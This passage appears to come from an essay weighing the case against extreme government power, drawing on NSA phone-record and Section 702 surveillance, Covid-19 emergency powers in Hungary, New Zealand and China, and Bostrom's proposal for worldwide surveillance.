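Officials also valued the reassurance that the records could give. In five of the 12 cases, the records suggested that a foreign plot didn't reach the United States, so investigators could concentrate on other leads. The board accepted that this "peace of mind" had some value, but doubted that it justified collecting everybody's records.

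Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody records the attacks that people decide not to attempt. Terrorists who fear that their calls will be intercepted have to use couriers, which slows them down. But a secret programme can't deter people who don't know it exists. Bin Laden was already avoiding phones because he feared ordinary interception, so bulk collection probably added little deterrence.

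The best evidence for the defenders came from the same board. In July 2014 it reported on Section 702, under which the NSA obtains the emails and calls of selected foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used this information. In about 30 cases, including Zazi's, the information had led the government to terrorists or plots it hadn't known about. The board concluded that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, but it worried about searches for Americans' messages. Because the board was willing to credit surveillance that worked, its verdict on the phone records is harder to dismiss as hostility to the NSA.

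### The replacement programme and the 2020 lapse

In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise bulk collection of phone records. Congress let the section expire on 1 June and passed the USA Freedom Act the next day. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the government could request only those within two steps of a specific number.

The new programme was narrower but still large. In 2018 the government had 11 targets, according to FCW, a trade publication. It received 434 million records, including duplicates, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that they covered more than 19 million phone numbers. That is an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target.

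Over three years the programme cost more than $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. Setzer (2020) recounts in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that after the first, the FBI looked into someone and decided to do nothing more. The second led to the programme's only significant investigation.

The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019 because of its cost, its low value and repeated errors in the data. The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent, which is consistent with the ratchet effect. Congress extended it by only three months, to 15 March 2020, then failed to agree on a longer renewal. The sunset clause therefore ended the authority, but the NSA had already stopped using it.

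### Section 702 in 2024 and 2026

It is harder to let a power expire under a sunset clause when the power is useful. McDaniel reported for NPR that, by the government's account, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure shows how much the government uses the information, but not how much it would lose if Section 702 lapsed.

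The main dispute is about Americans who communicate with the foreign targets. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for 133 people arrested during protests in 2020, though neither group had much to do with foreign intelligence.

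In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for Section 702 searches about Americans failed on a tie, 212 to 212, according to The Record. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with 56 changes. Supporters and critics disagree about what the results show, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*. The FBI's count of searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports. If the FBI could manage with 94% fewer searches, it probably hadn't needed most of the earlier ones. A warrant rule would also burden it much less now. Opponents of the rule, such as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, still think warrants would make intelligence collection difficult or impossible, and want Congress to make Section 702 permanent.

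When the law next came up for renewal, President Trump wanted an 18-month extension and cited military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Congress passed only two extensions, of 10 and 45 days. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Many of these Democrats had been willing to grant the power but changed their minds because of who might use it.

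Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals outlast the law. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Six days before the expiry, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would restore something like the 2001 arrangement, in which the president authorised surveillance on his own.

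Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, denied that the lapse was "a horrific risk". But he told Michigan Public (2026) that accepting any risk was irresponsible when "We can make it zero". His reasoning is close to Cheney's because it makes the size of the risk irrelevant. It is reasonable only if renewing the law does no harm, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties tried to renew it before the new members arrived. One Republican senator proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Congress had not restored the law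 by 4 December. A sunset clause forces a vote on renewal, but whoever controls the timetable can still choose whether outgoing or incoming members vote.

### Evidence the public could not see

Some of this secrecy was necessary, since terrorists could use a published list of targets to work out which phones to stop using. But the government also kept its interpretation of the law secret, and the board argued that an ongoing programme affecting Americans' rights shouldn't depend on a reading that isn't apparent from the text. Voters would have learned from a public debate about the word "relevant" that the government was collecting their phone records, and the debate would have revealed little to terrorists.

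Secrecy also meant that outsiders could learn almost nothing from the government's claims of success. An agency with a useful programme will say that it has stopped dozens of plots, but an agency with a useless one may say the same, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The claim about Section 702 turned out to be largely true and the one about phone records largely false, but in June 2013 the public could not tell which was which. Independent auditors with access to the files could, but that kind of check is easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum.

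The problem remains in a milder form. Wyden agreed to the 45-day extension in April 2026 only after the intelligence committee's leaders promised to ask for the March court opinion to be released, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The order that allows the surveillance to continue was still secret in December.

Someone following the rule in the autumn of 2001 would have supported surveillance of foreign suspects, fast access to the phone records of anyone they called, and better communication between the CIA and the FBI. Another attack seemed likely, so they might even have accepted bulk collection for a few months if independent auditors had to report on it before any renewal. They would have opposed it by 2006, when nearly five years of results included no foiled plot. But almost nobody outside the government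 knew about the collection, so following the rule would have required objecting in 2001 to letting the government interpret its new powers in secret.

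## Emergency powers in the Covid-19 pandemic

The public could learn about the powers that governments took in early 2020 without leaks, because stay-at-home orders were plainly visible. Almost every government faced the same virus within a few months, but their responses differed widely. Researchers could therefore compare how many countries responded to the same threat, which they can't do with a single war or terrorist attack.

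On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it. Hospitals in northern Italy were already running out of intensive care beds. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, despite extensive government measures. For the heuristic against advocating extreme government power, the main question is how much the extra power reduced this danger and what risks it created.

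### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency usually lets ministers bypass parliament and suspend some rights. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The data came from V-Dem, a research institute that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate the health of democracy in each country. The researchers summarized an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which reported 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time.

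An increase of 75% can still be small in absolute terms. If a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance under a state of emergency would be 3.5%. Even if the emergency caused the whole difference, it would add only 1.5 percentage points. That risk is worth taking to stop a deadly pandemic, but not to build a wall on the Mexican border, which was President Trump's purpose when he declared an emergency in 2019.

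The emergency probably doesn't cause the whole difference, because a crisis can lead to both an emergency and a decline. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency and used it to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But the coup attempt would have strained Turkish democracy even without the emergency, and Erdoğan had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development and inequality, but they couldn't control for a leader's intentions. Their first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. That edition estimated the increase at 59%, so the estimate also depends on how they did the analysis.

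The pandemic reduces this problem, because the virus reached healthy and sick democracies alike.

### Constitutions that reward an emergency

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency because of the virus. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) asked what distinguished these governments from the rest in *This time is different?*. They scored each constitution on how difficult it makes declaring an emergency and how much power the government gains by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights, dissolve parliament, seize property or censor the press.

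Governments that stood to gain more power from declaring an emergency were much more likely to declare one, in democracies as well as autocracies. How hard it was to declare one made no clear difference, although Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* (2024) that making it easier leads governments to declare more emergencies after natural disasters. Countries with few hospital beds were no more likely to declare an emergency, which is odd if governments were trying to protect their hospitals.

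Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like power-maximisers and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their results don't support the second claim, since governments were more likely to declare an emergency as known infections rose. The first claim is also open to doubt, because even a government that only wants to save lives has more reason to declare an emergency if doing so gives it useful powers. But the score also includes the power to dissolve parliament, which can't slow a virus.

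How governments used the power is a better test of their motives. Bjørnskov and Voigt looked at 132 incidents in which governments arrested or obstructed journalists or passed laws against them, and found that governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to be responsible. Among autocracies, though, 52% of those whose constitutions offered large gains from an emergency arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered small gains.

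A formal declaration is also a poor sign of how much power a government is using. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring a state of emergency. Past abuses have made states of emergency very unpopular in both countries, which may be why their governments avoided declaring them. Someone following the rule should look at what a government can do and who can stop it.

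In a later paper, *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and in countries whose constitutions had more permissive emergency provisions. Autocrats may have broken the law less often because their constitutions already allowed them to do what they wanted.

### Violations of democratic standards and death rates

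Severe restrictions can be compatible with democracy if they are necessary, temporary and open to challenge. V-Dem's Pandemic Backsliding project tried to separate such restrictions from abuses. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) recorded how 144 governments behaved between March and December 2020. A lockdown counted as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate or discriminatory, or if the police enforced it abusively. School closures and postponed elections weren't counted as violations in themselves either.

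| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Only 14 of the 144 countries had no violations. Amnesty International reported that police enforcing Kenya's curfew killed at least 21 people in about four months.

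Edgell and colleagues then tested whether violations were associated with fewer deaths. After accounting for each country's health spending, the age of its population and its level of democracy before the pandemic, they found no overall relationship between violations and reported Covid deaths. They also found none with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in the 63 countries with data. Excess deaths are harder to hide than Covid deaths, because a government has to conceal the death itself, not just its cause.

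Three of the seven kinds of violation were correlated with reported deaths. Countries with discriminatory measures reported fewer deaths, but this result didn't hold up in other versions of the analysis. Countries that restricted the media also reported fewer deaths, but probably because nobody could contradict the official figures. Tanzania and Turkmenistan both silenced reporters and admitted to few or no deaths for long periods. Countries with abusive policing had more deaths. Violence may have made people less willing to obey, or the police may have been more violent where people were already disobeying.

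These results don't prove that violations were useless, because the data cover only nine months, and violations were associated with more deaths in the third quarter of 2020 but fewer in the fourth. But advocates of extra power had claimed a benefit large enough to justify it, and a benefit that large should have been easier to find. Similarly, in an earlier study of natural disasters, *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency power, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They hadn't expected this, and suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext instead of concentrating on the rescue.

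The violations decreased in 55 countries and increased in 14 between the second and fourth quarters of 2020. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that the decline continued into 2021. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 countries had minor violations or none by the second quarter of 2021, compared with 48 a year earlier. Governments postponed 80 elections in the first two years of the pandemic but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. The ratchet effect was weaker for pandemic powers than Higgs's theory would suggest.

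Formal safeguards seem to have helped least where they were most needed. The main human rights treaty requires governments that suspend rights in an emergency to notify the United Nations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* links notification to less abuse, but not reliably in countries where democracy was already declining.

### Hungary's rule by decree

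Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister since 2010, and his party had two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. On 30 March 2020 parliament passed a law that let his government rule by decree with no end date. The law also set a prison sentence of up to five years for spreading false information that hindered the response to the virus. V-Dem listed Hungary among 48 countries where the pandemic put democracy at high risk.

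Orbán's supporters answered that parliament was still sitting and could take the power back, and in June 2020 it did. The critics seemed to have been too alarmed until that November, when the government declared a new "state of danger", which parliament kept extending. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger, and the government cited the war in Ukraine instead of the pandemic as its reason for ruling by decree.

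By 2026 Orbán's government was using the power for matters that had little to do with either emergency. That February it ordered courts by decree to drop pending cases about a tax on richer local councils, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026). The constitution by then required parliament to authorise decrees that overrode its laws, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that this did little to constrain a government that controlled two-thirds of the votes (Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, summarises its brief).

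Voters ended Orbán's rule in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats. The new government let the state of danger expire on 13 May. Orbán's emergency powers never quite reached the third step of the scale, because he could still lose an election and he accepted the result. However, Magyar's government has kept a separate emergency over migration that dates from 2016. In September it extended that emergency to the end of the year, although the conditions for it no longer exist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). Lührmann and Rooney warned in 2019 that politicians who defeat a would-be autocrat have less reason to give up his powers once they hold them.

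Hungary's decrees don't seem to have saved many lives. The country ended the pandemic with one of the highest reported death rates in the world, nearly 5,000 per million people. Other countries in the region also did badly, so the decrees may not have made things worse.

### New Zealand's reviewed restrictions

New Zealand restricted daily life more than Hungary did in the spring of 2020. The government closed the border to nearly all foreigners and then, in late March, ordered almost everyone to stay at home. But the state of emergency expired after seven days unless ministers renewed it, and they let it end in May. While parliament wasn't sitting, the leader of the opposition chaired a committee that questioned ministers in public. A new law in May replaced the improvised powers and would expire unless MPs renewed it every 90 days.

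In August 2020 the High Court ruled that the government's order to stay at home had no proper legal basis during the first nine days of the lockdown, although it considered the order justified. The government held that year's election four weeks late because of an outbreak. It lifted most restrictions in September 2022 and the last of them in August 2023.

New Zealand's excess mortality over the whole pandemic was close to zero. Its remote island location helped, but Hungary's government had more power over its courts and press and got a far worse result. The microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles, quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that New Zealanders also spent less time in lockdown than people in many other countries.

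Even with these checks, some measures went too far. According to the NZ Herald, a royal commission reported in 2024 that the government had applied some vaccine requirements "too broadly" and for too long, which harmed families and damaged trust. The commission thought this loss of trust might make it harder to respond to another pandemic. In its second report, in March 2026, it called the response one of the best in the world but said it had left "scars" (The Guardian, 2026). Aucklanders had spent more than six months in lockdown. The government statement *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (Beehive, 2026) says that some people still feel a loss of social cohesion.

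Simeon Brown, a minister in the next government, said the report showed that ministers had options to end restrictions earlier (RNZ (2026)). He had a political interest in saying so, but the commission's finding about vaccine requirements supports part of his complaint. The 90-day votes were probably too weak a check to make ministers end restrictions sooner. After the 2020 election the governing party had a majority by itself, so it could renew its own powers, much as Orbán's party did. New Zealand differed from Hungary in that its judges were independent, its press was free and its government didn't look for a new emergency when the old one ended.

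According to Murdoch, the commission also wants parliament to define pandemic powers in advance, with conditions, safeguards and regular review. Ministers would then improvise less in the next pandemic, and opponents could object to a power before fear made people willing to grant it.

### China's zero-Covid policy

China is the best example for people who think unchecked power saves lives. On 23 January 2020 the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, for 76 days. By spring it had nearly eliminated the virus, and reported almost no Covid deaths between May 2020 and early 2022. Edgell and colleagues cite evidence that officials undercounted deaths in the first outbreak, but nobody could have hidden an epidemic as large as America's for two years.

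The same unchecked power had helped the virus to spread. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness at the end of December 2019, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Researchers at the University of Southampton later estimated that China could have cut its early cases by 95% by acting three weeks sooner. Caplan's point about Stalin applies here too, because officials who fear punishment are slow to pass on bad news.

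China kept trying to eliminate the virus after the Omicron variant made this much harder. In the spring of 2022 the government confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and many struggled to get food. It also required people to carry a health code on their phones, which turned red if they might be infected. That June, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 people who wanted to protest because their banks had frozen their savings. The government punished the officials after a public outcry, but the episode shows how easily officials can use a tool for tracing infections to stop a demonstration.

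In November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims, and protests spread to several cities. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions with almost no preparation. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. American researchers estimated that 1.87 million more people than normal died in the next two months, whereas officials at first announced about 60,000 deaths in hospitals.

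If the higher estimate is right, China lost about 1,300 people per million in that wave, less than half of America's official toll for the whole pandemic, so zero-Covid probably saved many lives. But New Zealand also kept the virus out until vaccines arrived, and it had given two doses to about 90% of people over 12 before Omicron spread there in early 2022. Its government remained subject to courts and elections, and its death rate was lower than China's. This suggests that the most useful measures were closed borders, quarantine and vaccination, all of which a democracy can use. China was much harder to protect, though, with long land borders and far more people, so the comparison doesn't prove that it could have done as well with courts and elections.

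### The cost of waiting

The pandemic also provides a serious argument against the rule, because distrust of government power can make a country act too late. If infections double every three or four days, a country that waits a week for better evidence will have three to five times as many. Edgell and colleagues cite two studies that found that more democratic countries were slower to impose lockdowns and close schools.

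Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. In November 2025 the country's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late". It cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of those in the first wave. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on assumptions about how people would have behaved that week. But even if the true number were a third as large, an earlier lockdown would have prevented more than 7,000 deaths.

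Love of liberty only partly explained the delay, because some ministers and advisers also feared that the public would tire of restrictions if they began too early. Still, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was reluctant to give orders, and when he closed the pubs he lamented that he was taking away an ancient right of free-born people.

The legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele call this kind of failure "executive underreach". Their examples are Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, then the presidents of the United States and Brazil, who played down the virus and did too little to protect people from it. Bjørnskov and Voigt accept that some governments underreached, but reply that many effective measures did not require a state of emergency.

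Critics of lockdowns also cite Sweden, which never ordered its population to stay at home. It had far more deaths in 2020 than Norway, Denmark or Finland, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. This makes it hard to claim that every country needed the harshest measures for as long as it kept them. But it doesn't show that doing nothing would have worked, because Sweden banned large gatherings and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily.

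The careful version of the rule was never meant to block quarantine or a few weeks of lockdown under a law that parliament can repeal. But someone who has learned to distrust emergency powers may distrust all of them, and in March 2020 nobody had time to work out where a lockdown stood on a four-step scale. The British inquiry thought that milder restrictions, introduced earlier, might have made the full lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, too much caution about ordinary public-health powers led to a more coercive measure.

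When evidence is weak, imposing a restriction with a short end date is better than waiting. In March 2020 a government didn't know how deadly the virus was or whether a lockdown would work, but it could order one for three weeks and learn a great deal before deciding whether to continue. Someone applying the rule sensibly would have supported such an order within days, as quickly as New Zealand's government issued one. On the same evidence they would have opposed Hungary's law, because nothing about the virus required decrees without an end date or prison for spreading false news. They would also have asked for stronger evidence at each renewal. By late 2021 scientists knew much more about the virus and most adults in rich countries had a vaccine, so ministers could no longer justify a restriction by saying there was no time to find out whether it worked.

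## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in November 2019, suggests that some future invention could let almost anybody kill millions of people, and that the only general protection might be to watch everyone in the world all the time. It also describes dangers that might give governments only hours to respond. Bostrom's fear resembles the virologist's, except that she is worried about a particular machine, while he asks whether to prepare for an invention that nobody has made yet.

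### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than good policy.

Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's example of a lucky draw. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found he could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had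 to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess why, and some would have succeeded.

Once people knew how to make the bomb, the state could have confiscated batteries and window panes. But extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities anyway. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors would live without glass or electricity, the police would raid their homes, and anyone caught with banned materials might be shot on the spot.

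The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

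Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. Both world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than 7.5% of the world's population. He sorts black balls into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
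| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a hugely destructive ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | An invention carries a hidden risk that even careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

The hidden risk sounds the least plausible, but experts have made large mistakes of this kind. A 1954 American bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion.

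Watching everybody would be needed mainly if mass destruction became easy. Governments don't need to catch polluters in the act, because emissions take years to do their damage. Watching citizens does little to stop their government from launching a first strike.

### Four possible responses

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing them extremely well, and creating a global authority that can make states cooperate. He argues that the first two wouldn't be enough by themselves.

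Bostrom calls stopping all invention "hardly realistic", and he thinks the world would lose so much that it would be a catastrophe in its own right. He prefers slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. But this approach mostly delays the danger, and it won't be enough if destruction stays much easier than protection.

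Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the punishment. How many of them it would take to devastate civilisation depends on the technology. One person might be enough with a perfect virus, but if each could destroy only one city, it might take hundreds or thousands. Bostrom doesn't know which kind of technology to expect, so he treats each order of magnitude for the number of people needed as about equally likely.

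Suppose, then, that the number of would-be destroyers needed to cause the disaster could be anything from one to 8,000, a range of 13 doublings, each equally likely to contain it. A campaign that halved the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent the disaster only if the number needed was between 4,000 and 8,000, which is about one chance in 13, or 8%. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

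That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks the world would need both to deal with a virus that could kill billions after a single release, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. He compares such a country, even a well-governed one, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. His full remedy therefore belongs on the fourth step of the scale, global power with no outside rival. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower that could impose the scheme on everyone else would be enough.

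### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI identifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and cars.

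To protect privacy, the system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He doesn't estimate the price at the time of writing. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at $140, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

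Bostrom also mentions that, without universal monitoring, a frightened government might lock up anyone to whom it gave more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, based on "unreliable indicators". He expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. Unlike Cheney's one percent doctrine, this policy might pass a comparison of expected losses, since each plotter could kill a million people. But that depends on the 1% estimate being roughly right, and nobody could have much data about people who destroy cities.

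### How far Bostrom endorses it

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends any of this. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe extreme policing and surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution". Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that critics have misunderstood Bostrom, and that his measures raise the risk of totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

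Bostrom thinks it's an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He writes that the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer is a considerable reason to bring them about, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He calls it a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance".

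He also says he will discuss the disadvantages very little because people already know them well, but he does list several. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and people who knew that everything they said was on record might become blandly conventional. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

Bostrom's defenders are right that he doesn't recommend building the panopticon. The critics' stronger point is that officials might use the paper to justify surveillance anyway. Its opening list of policy implications includes the claim that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The list also suggests milder measures, such as background checks in laboratories, but it contains no warning about tyranny. A minister who read only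 that page could quote it in support of a surveillance bill.

The standing rule permits research, and most of the paper is research. The paper comes closest to breaking the rule near the end, where Bostrom advises anyone who could influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to get general protection.

### People who want mass destruction

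One objection is that hardly anybody wants to destroy civilisation. Most terrorists have political goals that a ruined world wouldn't serve, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. The few who want destruction for its own sake tend to lack money and skill. Even the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had both, failed to hurt anyone when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but its nerve gas attack on the subway two years later killed more than a dozen people.

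This is good evidence that mass murder is currently harder than it looks, but weaker evidence about a black ball, because Bostrom is worried about an invention that would make skill unnecessary. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them if they had succeeded.

Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the number of would-be destroyers as though surveillance couldn't change it. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie's father to death, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates many such people in real life. Surveillance could then start a vicious circle in which it radicalises people and governments respond with more surveillance.

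A novel can't show how large this effect is. On Bostrom's assumptions it may be small, for the same reason that reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps little. If surveillance doubled their number from 8,000 to 16,000, the risk would rise by only about 8%. The effect would matter much more if there were hardly any would-be destroyers already, because surveillance might then create the first one.

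### Faster invention as protection

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that invention is a better defence against black balls than surveillance. He thinks nearly every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. If an urn held only a black ball and its antidote, people drawing one ball at a time would draw the black ball first half the time and die, but they would be safe if they drew both together. Tabarrok concludes that a free society where many people invent quickly will have the antidote in time more often than one that proceeds slowly.

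But a defensive technology protects people only once it reaches them. An attacker has to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020 and designed vaccines within weeks, but most people who wanted one had to wait until 2021. If an engineered virus killed half of those it infected, that delay would be long enough to devastate civilisation.

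Tabarrok's argument is about how likely a black ball is. If vaccines could stop a virus in time, that virus wouldn't be a black ball by Bostrom's definition, so the argument doesn't show what to do about a virus that vaccines can't stop.

The world's safe record so far is also only limited reassurance. Suppose people have made a billion inventions without drawing a black ball. If one ball in every 1.4 billion were black, there would be about a 50% chance of that record. Tabarrok projects that in 200 years people might make three billion inventions a year, which at that frequency would include about two black balls annually. That frequency is a pessimistic assumption, but the record doesn't rule it out.

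### The state as a source of danger

Tabarrok also argues that a world surveillance state would make dangerous inventions more likely. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would suppress any invention that might help its rivals, including some antidotes to dangerous ones. It would also want new weapons and better AI for itself. He adds that governments don't always solve problems they have the power to solve. For example, economists have criticised farm subsidies for centuries, but nearly every country still pays them.

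The Soviet Union is some evidence for his view. In the 1970s it joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The secret police watched Soviet citizens closely, but they worked for the same government as the people making the weapons. A world state should be less tempted to build such weapons because it would have no foreign enemies, though it might still fear rebels.

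The surveillance state could also cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Tabarrok thinks at least 15% of the world's people would probably resist it, so killing all of them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Assuming the state would kill them all is extreme, since most tyrannies frighten or imprison their opponents. But by Rummel's estimate, the Khmer Rouge killed about twice that share of Cambodia's people.

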